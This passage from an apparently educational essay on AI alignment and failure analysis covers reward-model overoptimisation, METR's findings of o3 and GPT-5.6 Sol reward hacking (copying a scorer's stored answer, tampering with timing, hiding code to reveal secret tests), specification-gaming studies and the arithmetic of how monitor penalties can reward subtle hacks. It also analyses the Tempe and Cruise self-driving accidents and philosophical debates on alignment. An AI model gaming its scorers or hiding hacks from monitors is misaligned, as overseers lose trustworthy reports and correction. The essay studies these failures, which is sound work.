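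The simplest method they tested is best-of-*n*: generate *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. A larger *n* means stronger optimisation. They measured how far the selected answers had moved from the chatbot's ordinary answers by a distance *d*, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-*n*, *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The true reward followed the curve

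true reward = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. With the invented values *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| Distance *d* | Answers generated, roughly | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.8 |
| 6 | 12 quadrillion | 0 |

The true reward is zero at *d* = 0 and at *d* = *a*/*b* = 6. The curve is symmetrical, so it peaks halfway between, at *d* = 3. The proxy score rises throughout this range, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement on both sides of the peak.

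The far end of the table is extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues generated at most 60,000 answers, which corresponds to a *d* of about 3.2. Nobody will generate 12 quadrillion answers to one question, but reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself instead of picking among its answers, can move much further from the starting point. They found a similar rise and fall with reinforcement learning, though the formula is slightly different.

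They attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn to favour length. Mild selection then picks fuller answers that are in fact better, but strong selection picks answers so long that length no longer goes with quality. The fault is in the learned reward model, and reading the code would not reveal it.

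These results come from one family of language models, GPT-3, with a simulated judge. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments do not model any gap between what human judges choose and what people really want. As an example of this gap, they cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also appears in newer methods that train the chatbot directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning describes it well there too. An explicit correction for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. A student who blames length for a failure therefore has a plausible diagnosis, but still needs to test whether correcting for length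 fixes it.

Collecting more human choices helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of log *M* and *K* sets the limit. As long as log *M* is the smaller, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 22% on this simplified formula, and optimising harder without more data would add nothing and risk lowering the true reward. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, but a large model again stood in for the human judges.

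### Systems that can describe the intent

The boat program had no concept of a race. Gao and colleagues likewise thought that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could do this, and by 2025 some models could.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a calculation on a graphics processor. The scorer checked the program's answer and timed it. The program o3 wrote found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the work seemed to take almost no time. The seven steps apply as before. METR wanted fast, correct code, but the score depended on a matching answer and a short measured time, and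 copying the stored answer did best on both. The fault lay in the environment, because the program being tested could access the scorer's answer and clock.

Unlike the boat, o3 could state what the user wanted. When METR asked it ten times whether its plan for this task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. METR also added instructions to another task, such as telling the model not to cheat. Over 20 runs for each wording, the instructions made almost no difference, and o3 planned to hack in most runs. A misunderstanding of the task alone therefore explains the boat's behavior much better than o3's.

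How often this happened depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked more on the second set because it could see the whole scoring function, but those tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model differed. The true rates may be higher, because when METR compared its two detection methods on an earlier model's runs, each missed cases that the other caught.

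METR's advice about repair is a good exercise in working out the highest-scoring behaviour. METR recommends using a second AI model to discover loopholes during training, then closing them in the scoring code. This is harder than penalising the hacks that the monitor catches, but it gives the system no reward for hiding them. To see how penalties could reward hiding, suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work scores 60, an undetected hack scores 100 and a detected hack scores −100. If the monitor catches every crude hack but only one subtle hack in ten, a subtle hack scores 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 on average, so training would favour subtle hacks over honest work. To reverse that, the monitor would have to catch more than one in five of the subtlest hacks that the system can find.

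Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked beyond programming, building eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, a customer-service assistant could send its rating link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones. In another, an assistant had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and could pass a loose check by inventing a summary. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models from 2025 least often.

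They also compared four pairs of models, each pair before and after reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason at length. The later model in each pair gamed the specification between 32% and 170% more often. This is fairly good evidence that the training matters, because each later model was developed from the earlier one. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, though, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to hack anything. Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of the setting, or letting it give up, reduced gaming substantially but did not end it. METR's more general instructions had hardly worked. The tasks and models differed, but naming the specific loophole may explain the better result, and a developer can name only the loopholes that someone has found.

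Reward hacking has also started to interfere with measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the secret tests. The estimate depended on how METR treated those runs:

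| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They all come from the same runs, yet the largest is more than twenty times the smallest. The model's ability can't be measured until someone decides what counts as doing the task.

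Hacks learned in training may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, among the evidence that rewards open to gaming can make models more likely to sabotage code, undermine oversight or deceive people. Consistent with this, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that measured misalignment rose clearly when models began to hack their rewards during training, but not in models that never learned to hack. Prompts that presented hacking as acceptable in that setting did not close the loophole, but they kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never hacked. According to the paper's full title, teaching models the same belief through made-up documents did not give this protection.

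In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Behaviour during a test can therefore harm people outside it. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage bad behaviour. Those efforts apply steps five and six of the boat analysis to far larger systems.

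### What each step asks of a student

Students need careful language, but no mathematics, to state the intent. They should write it down before they see the reward, or they may describe whatever the reward measures. Comparing behaviour with the intent can be harder than it looks. In one of METR's programming tasks, models often wrote code to read answers that they wrongly assumed were available. METR was unsure whether to call this cheating but decided to count it. The calculations above don't depend on whether a designer who chose a poor reward also did something morally wrong, which is a separate question.

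Students need arithmetic and the idea of an optimum to write down the reward and find the behaviour that scores highest. For the boat, multiplication and addition are enough. The difficult part is remembering that "highest" means highest among all the things the system could do, including the late finish that nobody had in mind. For penalties that apply only some of the time, students also need averages. They can find the peak of the best-of-*n* curve from the table or by symmetry, without calculus.

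To locate the fault, students need to know some reinforcement learning, specifically that training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, that it may never find the best behaviour, and that a system can keep a habit after the rewards stop. METR's results make little sense without the last point, because METR's tests gave o3 no reward. METR takes the hacking as evidence of what the model had learned in training. A student who knew only the boat example might look for the fault in METR's test instead of in o3's training.

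Finding faults in an environment usually requires reading code. METR reports that a hack can be easy to spot when the model describes its own strategy, but that other cases require familiarity with the task and close reading of the program. Repairing a scorer takes at least as much skill. To test the repair, students need to run the system again or have a teacher who has already run it and can show them what happened.

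*CS 690S* (2026), a semester-long alignment course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, strongly recommends much more preparation: programming, linear algebra, probability, multivariate calculus, graduate-level machine learning and some reinforcement learning. Its students implement and evaluate learning algorithms, and spend one 75-minute meeting on reward hacking. A first-year class could work through the boat's three strategies by hand in that time, but would need help to find out how o3 reached the scorer's stored answer.

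## How do self-driving car accidents look as dilemmas and as engineering failures?

A teacher who can't rerun an AI system in class can still teach from an accident that someone else has investigated. Two well-documented accidents involved self-driving cars, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and the other in San Francisco in 2023. Self-driving cars also appear in a well-known set of imagined accidents in which the car must choose whom to hit. Explaining the real accidents takes many of the same steps as explaining reward hacking, from stating what the designers wanted to testing a fix, although neither accident was a case of reward hacking.

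### Choosing whom to hit

The imagined accidents come from the Moral Machine, a website run from MIT that collects people's judgements about how self-driving cars should behave. In one, a car must either continue straight and kill two jaywalkers or swerve and kill one person who is crossing legally. Kopec and colleagues describe how Meica Magnani used the site in the first of her two sessions for Northeastern's AI course.

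Students worked through a list of these choices in small groups and then as a class, picking out the factors that seemed to matter morally. Magnani then introduced the difference between descriptive ethics, which studies what people think is right, and normative ethics, which studies what is right. This gave the class a way to question the website itself, because a survey can show that most people would spare the person crossing legally without settling whether a car should follow the majority.

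After the dilemmas, students heard a short lecture on stakeholder analysis, then considered who would be affected by self-driving cars, what those people had at stake and where their interests might conflict. They suggested technical changes or policies that might reduce the conflicts, and criticised each other's suggestions. They ended by discussing how widespread use of the cars might change institutions and norms. In all, the session had about 30 minutes of lecture, 30 of group work and 40 of class discussion.

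Stakeholder analysis could lead students into failure analysis, because a student who lists jaywalkers among the people affected has a reason to ask what the car does when it encounters one. The Moral Machine scenario specifies that two people are ahead, that they are jaywalking and that they will die if the car doesn't swerve, whereas the car in Tempe had no such information.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents to find their causes, and its rules keep it from assigning blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away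 and travelling at 44 mph, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
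| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The changing labels mattered because the system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it relabeled a woman walking steadily across the road, it treated her as a new object with no history. It also predicted an object's path from its type, expecting vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane and treating unknown objects as stationary. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the system did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept tracking someone as a pedestrian.

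Uber knew that people crossed there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its human operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The operators' training included dummies that simulated jaywalkers. *Embedded EthiCS*, the 2019 account of Harvard's programme, mentions self-driving cars that can't cope with jaywalkers as an example of ethical assessment that came only after the harm.

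The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not warn the operator during that second. Another rule then allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

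A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the failure to predict her path mattered more than the one-second delay, though a class might well blame the delay. Uber capped braking at 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) and allowed it to build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, and ignoring any lag in the brakes, the car needed about 130 feet to stop when it recognised the emergency, but it had only about 73. Braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. When the system first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car had about 164 feet left and needed about 137, so it could have stopped within Uber's limits if it had predicted her path by then.

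Uber later repaired the prediction and the braking. The revised system keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes and allows for pedestrians crossing mid-block. It no longer delays emergency braking, and it brakes hard even when that will only make a collision less severe. Braking can also build up four times as fast. In the same rough calculation, braking that way from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. Uber simulated the accident with newer software and reported that the car would have braked in time. This test was necessary, but Uber knew which accident it had to prevent, so the result is only weak evidence of how the car would handle an unfamiliar one.

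The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The two systems' radars might have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the car with Volvo's system on avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the accident, Uber and Volvo solved these problems and kept both systems on.

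Uber relied on the operator to step in when the software failed. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that can come from supervising a machine that usually works.

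Uber had made this worse. About five months earlier it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, partly so that it could run more test cars. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no safety division. The NTSB concluded that an inadequate safety culture led to the poor oversight and risk assessment. It also listed the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. The road also had a fixable flaw. A decorative brick area on the central reservation looked like a footpath, despite signs that prohibited crossing, and the city later replaced the brick with rocks.

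### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) gave a California regulator the results of two investigations it had commissioned: a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, and a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel of what Cruise had told officials.

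Exponent found that the car might not have been able to avoid the first impact. The pedestrian landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car would have had to start braking at that moment to miss her, but it started 0.25 seconds before impact. A reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but an attentive one would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

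The car drove on because its system misidentified where it had been hit. Just before impact, its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The tracking data placed her beside the car when she was in front of it, so the system registered a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but for this side collision the system directed the car to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the system did not classify the spot as a stopping place and the car moved off, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped because one rear wheel was rotating differently from the others, which the system treated as a malfunction.

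Cruise's system recognised the pedestrian only intermittently, but Exponent ruled out her changing classification as a cause of the dragging. After a collision, the car treats everything that isn't a vehicle as if it were a person, so the label made no difference. The system had her position wrong, and a better classifier would not necessarily have corrected that. A student who had just studied Tempe might still blame the classification, because the pedestrian's classification changed there too.

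Outsiders can check only part of this explanation. Exponent was working for Cruise and relied on Cruise's data. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that the published analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants (Stanford CIS, 2024). A class can follow the main chain of causes but can't examine the code behind it.

Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging was a different problem. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed federal and state regulators on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably kept the regulators from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Journalists saw a shorter video that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. Executives had concentrated on correcting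 early reports that wrongly blamed Cruise for the whole accident.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff.

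### A philosopher teaches the accident

Michael Pope used this accident in Harvard's course on planning and learning methods in AI. According to the Harvard Gazette, he asked students how to design systems for such unpredictable situations, and how to think about the training and learning models inside them. These questions are about improving a system that went wrong, and a philosopher led the discussion. The class is therefore direct evidence that a philosophy-led module can be built around a failure.

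This is only one class, though, and the newspaper reports the questions but not the students' answers, so we don't know whether they traced the dragging to the car mistaking the impact for a side collision, or proposed a repair and tested it. Pope also described the challenge as improving design where collisions are unavoidable. That fits the first impact, but the dragging was avoidable because the car only had to stay where it was. His question about training may also direct students to the wrong part of the system. In the published analysis, the immediate causes were a bad position estimate and a mislabelled map, and more training would not correct the map.

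### Are trolley cases any use?

Philosophers disagree about whether imagined crashes help anyone design a car. The Moral Machine's choices are based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that these cases are a poor focus for the ethics of self-driving cars. They require a car that has too little control to avoid a collision but enough to choose its victim. They also tend to assume that a designer writes explicit rules for such moments, and they pose a moral question when a society whose members disagree may need a political answer.

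Himmelreich would look instead at ordinary driving, such as approaching a crosswalk with a limited view or turning across oncoming traffic. A small change in how cautiously one car approaches a crosswalk matters little, but across a fleet it affects the safety and travel time of many people. The real accidents support his view. In Tempe, the system planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later it could no longer do so. In San Francisco, the car had less than a second to respond after the pedestrian landed in its lane. Trolley cases are therefore a bad sample of the decisions designers face, although his argument doesn't rule out ever having to choose between victims.

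Heather Roff's *The Folly of Trolleys* (2018), written for the Brookings Institution, argues that the trolley problem misdescribes how a self-driving car makes decisions. The car has uncertain information about its surroundings, so it estimates how likely different situations are and picks the action with the best expected result according to values its designers have set. It doesn't recognise a dilemma and then consult a moral theory. Roff wants people to examine the designers' values and the wider social effects of the cars. She is right about how the car decides, but if the designers' values treat hitting one thing as worse than hitting another, they have still ranked the harms, and people can ask whether that ranking is defensible.

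In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020), Geoff Keeling rejects several arguments for ignoring trolley cases, including the claims that such collisions won't happen and that machine learning leaves no room for moral deliberation. An imagined case can be useful without being realistic because, like a controlled experiment, it holds everything fixed except the feature being examined. For example, the conclusion that jaywalking shouldn't reduce a person's claim to protection is relevant to a car that must weigh small risks to many people.

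This answers the complaint that trolley cases are too artificial to matter. It doesn't show that they should take up much of a short module, or that they help students discover why a car failed to predict someone's path. Northeastern uses them as an opening exercise that students then criticise, which is fairly easy to defend even if Himmelreich and Roff are mostly right.

### What each framing leaves out

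A student who learns about self-driving cars only through dilemmas will probably take perception for granted. Choosing between two jaywalkers and one lawful pedestrian gives the student no reason to ask whether the car can recognise any of them, what it does when it changes how it classifies them, or whether anyone is watching the road. The student may also assume that the two options are the only ones. In Tempe, better prediction would have given the car time to stop without anyone having to choose a victim.

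A student who studies only the software faults will miss other problems. Uber's decision to put one operator in each car gave up some safety for more testing, and the people crossing the road had no say in it. Fixing the software also doesn't settle whether Uber should have been testing that system on public roads at all. Repairing Cruise's collision detector would not have made the company tell regulators about the dragging. The tradeoff framing isn't much better here, because Cruise could have corrected a false news story without leaving out the rest of what happened. Stanford CIS distinguishes being trusted from being trustworthy, which a philosopher could use in class. It therefore objects to talk of Cruise "restoring" trust and asks what the company must do to earn it.

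There are also value conflicts inside the engineering. Suppose a car estimates a probability *p* that an obstacle is real. Hard braking prevents an amount of harm *H* if the obstacle is real, and causes an amount of harm *F* if it isn't, perhaps because the car behind runs into it. Braking does less harm on average when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F*/(*F* + *H*).

If *H* is 50 times *F*, the car should brake whenever *p* is above about 2%. If *H* is only five times *F*, the threshold rises to about 17%. Engineers can improve the estimate of *p*, but they must also decide how to compare the harms, which fall on different people. A missed obstacle may kill a pedestrian, while a false alarm endangers passengers and following drivers. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode before the Tempe crash, another vehicle hit the test car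 from behind, although the NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed needless braking.

Failure analysis can make this conflict smaller. Better tracking reduces both kinds of mistake, and Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 before, so lower speeds may have made the change easier.

Cruise faced a similar choice when it decided what a car should do after a collision. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, where it might cause another accident, but stopping in place protects anyone trapped underneath. Correcting the map and the position estimate would help the car respond correctly more often. It will still sometimes be unable to determine where it was hit, so the designers have to decide which mistake they would rather it make.

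## Is a badly chosen objective a moral problem, a technical problem or both?

Deciding what a car should do after a collision is partly an engineering problem and partly a moral choice. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) draws the same distinction for AI in general. The technical part of alignment is getting values or principles into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative part is deciding what those values or principles should be. He lists reward hacking among the technical problems.

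If the moral and technical parts of the problem were independent, engineers could learn to load any values into a machine and leave the choice of values for later. Gabriel calls this the "simple thesis" and gives reasons to doubt it. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a total score, which resembles utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Many other moral theories include rights, which rule out doing certain things to a person however much others would gain. Gabriel suspects that designers may find it hard to keep a score-maximising system within such limits.

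Suppose a delivery robot loses 50 points whenever it drives through a private garden. If a shortcut through the garden earns it 60 points, the robot will trespass, because the penalty only reduces the reward for that route and doesn't rule it out. Raising the penalty to 500 points stops the robot only until some delivery earns it more than that. The designers could instead forbid the robot from entering any garden, but then they have to specify in advance everything that counts as one.

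Engineers can't avoid moral choices by letting a system learn values from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and infers a reward function that explains it. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a driver who slows down near a school may care about children or about fines. Even if engineers could identify the right one, someone would have to choose whose behaviour the program should learn from, and Gabriel points out that we can't determine what people ought to do from what they do.

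His article also gives the full list of targets from which the Stanford slides took their four meanings of "should":

| Target | What the system does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It takes my words too literally |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean | I may mean something foolish or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | I may choose what harms me, or expect little because I have always had little |
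| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | I may still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | What is objectively good for me | What benefits me may wrong others, as theft does |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | People disagree about morality and about who should decide |

Gabriel uses the boat race to illustrate how instructions can fail to capture what designers intend, and students who analyse it are learning to close that gap. The targets he lists after intentions matter because a system can do exactly what its designers meant and still do wrong. He favours principles that combine several of these targets and are chosen through a process that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

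The focus is narrower in practice. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers rely heavily on preferences, for instance by giving users what their clicks suggest they want, even though this may not benefit the users and may harm other people. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that alignment research has tended to consider one system serving one person. In that case nobody else can dispute the goal, which may partly explain why alignment researchers talk so readily about failure.

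### When there is nothing to weigh

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that critics in AI ethics debates often ask whether a system is fair, transparent or open to misuse without first asking whether it works. "If a product works, we can weigh its costs and benefits," they write, but a product that doesn't work should not be on the market.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" examines 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly did harm, selected from a public database of more than 800 AI controversies. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as predicting criminality from a face. Others had engineering mistakes, broke down in conditions their makers had not tested, or never had the abilities their sellers claimed. New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with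 a reported error rate of 100%. Because the cases were selected for failure, they can't show how common failure is, but they do show that nobody should assume a system works because a government has bought it.

One of these cases, Idaho's Medicaid formula, would be easy to teach badly. The state built the formula in 2011 to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some people's allowances fell sharply, and the state called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered it to disclose the details. A lawyer for the people affected said the developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors, then fitted the formula to the rest. A class using the tradeoff framing might debate how the state should balance care against a limited budget, but a formula built on data that bad would probably not have delivered the balance the class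 chose.

The same assumption can affect lessons on fairness. Raji and colleagues observe that people who audit AI hiring tools mostly compare how often the tools select members of different groups, and rarely report whether the scores predict job performance. Students who design a fair hiring algorithm, as Harvard's did, could also fail to report this.

Reward hacking makes the case against weighing values even clearer, because the gaming often serves nobody's values. A boat that circles a lagoon is useless to a designer, whether they want speed or safety. The program that o3 wrote to copy METR's stored answer would be worthless on any new problem. A student who tries to balance competing interests will find none that favour the gaming.

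A high score on a badly chosen objective sometimes benefits someone. A video site that trains its recommendations on viewing time may leave its viewers worse off while earning more from advertising. An engineer could call viewing time a bad proxy for what viewers want, but the company could reply that the system did what it was meant to do.

Raji and colleagues also support alignment researchers only in part. They called worries about misspecified objectives and loss of control "extremely premature", because these worries rest on the assumption that the industry can get AI systems to carry out any clearly stated objective. The reward hacking found since 2025 is evidence against calling them premature. But it also supports part of Raji and colleagues' reasoning, because o3 usually planned to cheat even when METR told it not to, so stating the objective clearly was not enough.

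They also don't claim that failures are free of moral choices. In one of their cases, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English test. ETS judged 58% of 58,459 British tests invalid, and the government began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests ETS called invalid, it wrongly rejected between about 340 and 10,000 of them. Better voice recognition would reduce that number, but someone would still have to decide how many false accusations to accept in order to catch more cheats.

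### Who decided what counts as correct?

Deborah Raji also co-wrote a criticism of the failure framing, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a short workshop paper that dates from about 2020. Raji and Dobbe object to judging accidents by what designers intended. The definition they criticise comes from a 2016 survey by Amodei and colleagues, in which an accident happens when designers have an objective in mind and their system produces harmful and unexpected results. By that definition, harm that the designers fully expected is not an accident.

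Raji and Dobbe use the example of the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve the company's film recommendations, which exposed customers' private viewing records. Someone who checked only whether the recommendations improved would have found nothing to fix. Customers were able to sue because American law protects video records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without that law. They want the people a system affects to help set its safety requirements, rather than only a small group of developers and entrepreneurs.

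They make a similar point about the Tempe accident. Uber was testing unfinished software on public roads, so it had to expect failures, and the missing safeguards mattered more than any one software fault. They overstate their evidence when they write that investigators declared the company's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause, because the NTSB named the operator's inattention instead. Their question about who accepted the risk on behalf of pedestrians doesn't depend on that detail.

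In another of their cases, a value conflict may have produced a bad proxy. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. Raji and Dobbe report that privacy laws kept Watson from patients' records, so it based its advice on official guidelines and journal articles, and the advice was often too general to help. Raji and colleagues later wrote, however, that Watson did work from leukaemia patients' records at the hospital but extracted the timing of treatments poorly. A class would have to know which account is right before it could tell whether the weak proxy resulted partly from protecting patients' privacy or whether better text processing might have helped.

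Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) make a more theoretical version of the argument in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system has yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not settled on a standard. A car's designers can find out how much room pedestrians like cars to leave them. If people disagree about how much passenger delay would justify a small reduction in pedestrians' risk, and no authority has set a rule, the designers can't find the answer in the same way.

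Dobbe and colleagues compare "safe" to the word "heap". If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, no particular grain seems to turn it into something else. One response is that an exact boundary exists but we don't know where it is, which suits engineers who hope to learn people's preferences from data. Another is that no description could capture everything that matters, which leads some critics to reject certain systems outright. A third is that a community sets the boundary by agreeing how to use the word, as people do when they adopt a formal definition of fairness. Dobbe and colleagues think each response is incomplete, and that developers need to give people ways to object throughout a system's life and keep open the option of not building the system.

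Anyone who calls a result a bug has already assumed what the correct result would be, and may not have noticed who chose it. This criticism is strong in the Netflix case but weak in the boat race, where nobody wanted the boat to circle. Even if every technological system is political, as Dobbe and colleagues hold, that doesn't help a student tell these two cases apart. Deliberation would not have corrected Idaho's records, but the errors came to light because people whose allowances had fallen went to court, which is good evidence for giving those affected a way to object. Dobbe (2025) has since made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

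### LaCroix's account

The philosopher Travis LaCroix tries to fit both sides into one theory. LaCroix (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, models alignment on the principal-agent problem, which economists study when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it, as a client relies on a lawyer. The philosopher Rune Nyrup sets out the theory in a review, *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2026). When people delegate a task to an AI system, things can go wrong along three "axes":

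- Objectives: the system works from a proxy that tracks the principal's aims badly.
- Information: the principal doesn't know something relevant about the system, such as what data its makers trained it on.
- Principals: several people have a stake in the system, and they differ in their aims or in what they know.

The boat race lies on the objectives axis and the Netflix dispute on the principals axis. LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a social problem, not a purely normative or technical one, because misalignment is always relative to somebody's aims. His book grew out of a mandatory course for computer science undergraduates, and he says in Durham University's *New book delves into the ethical dilemmas of using AI* (2025) that he wrote it after struggling to find a suitable textbook.

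Nyrup accepts the objectives axis but thinks the theory is applied too broadly elsewhere. A child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips has suffered a grave injustice, but she never delegated a task to anyone, and her exclusion is part of the injustice. He also doubts the comparison with human agents, because they usually know more about their own conduct than their principals do, and an AI system may not. In METR's tests, o3 answered that its plan went against the user's intention, so it is perhaps closer to a human agent than he allows, although one such answer doesn't show that a model can report reliably on itself.

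The boat example also poses a difficulty for LaCroix's claim, in the earlier paper *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), that asymmetric information is the real cause of alignment problems. The boat's designers knew the whole scoring rule. They lacked only a prediction of what behaviour it would produce in training, and the boat had no such prediction either, so it had no information that they lacked.

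### An algorithm that mistook cost for need

A health-care algorithm is a harder case than the boat or Netflix. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems use to choose patients for a programme of extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software automatically identifies patients above the 97th percentile of its risk score and prompts doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th. The researchers compared scores with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

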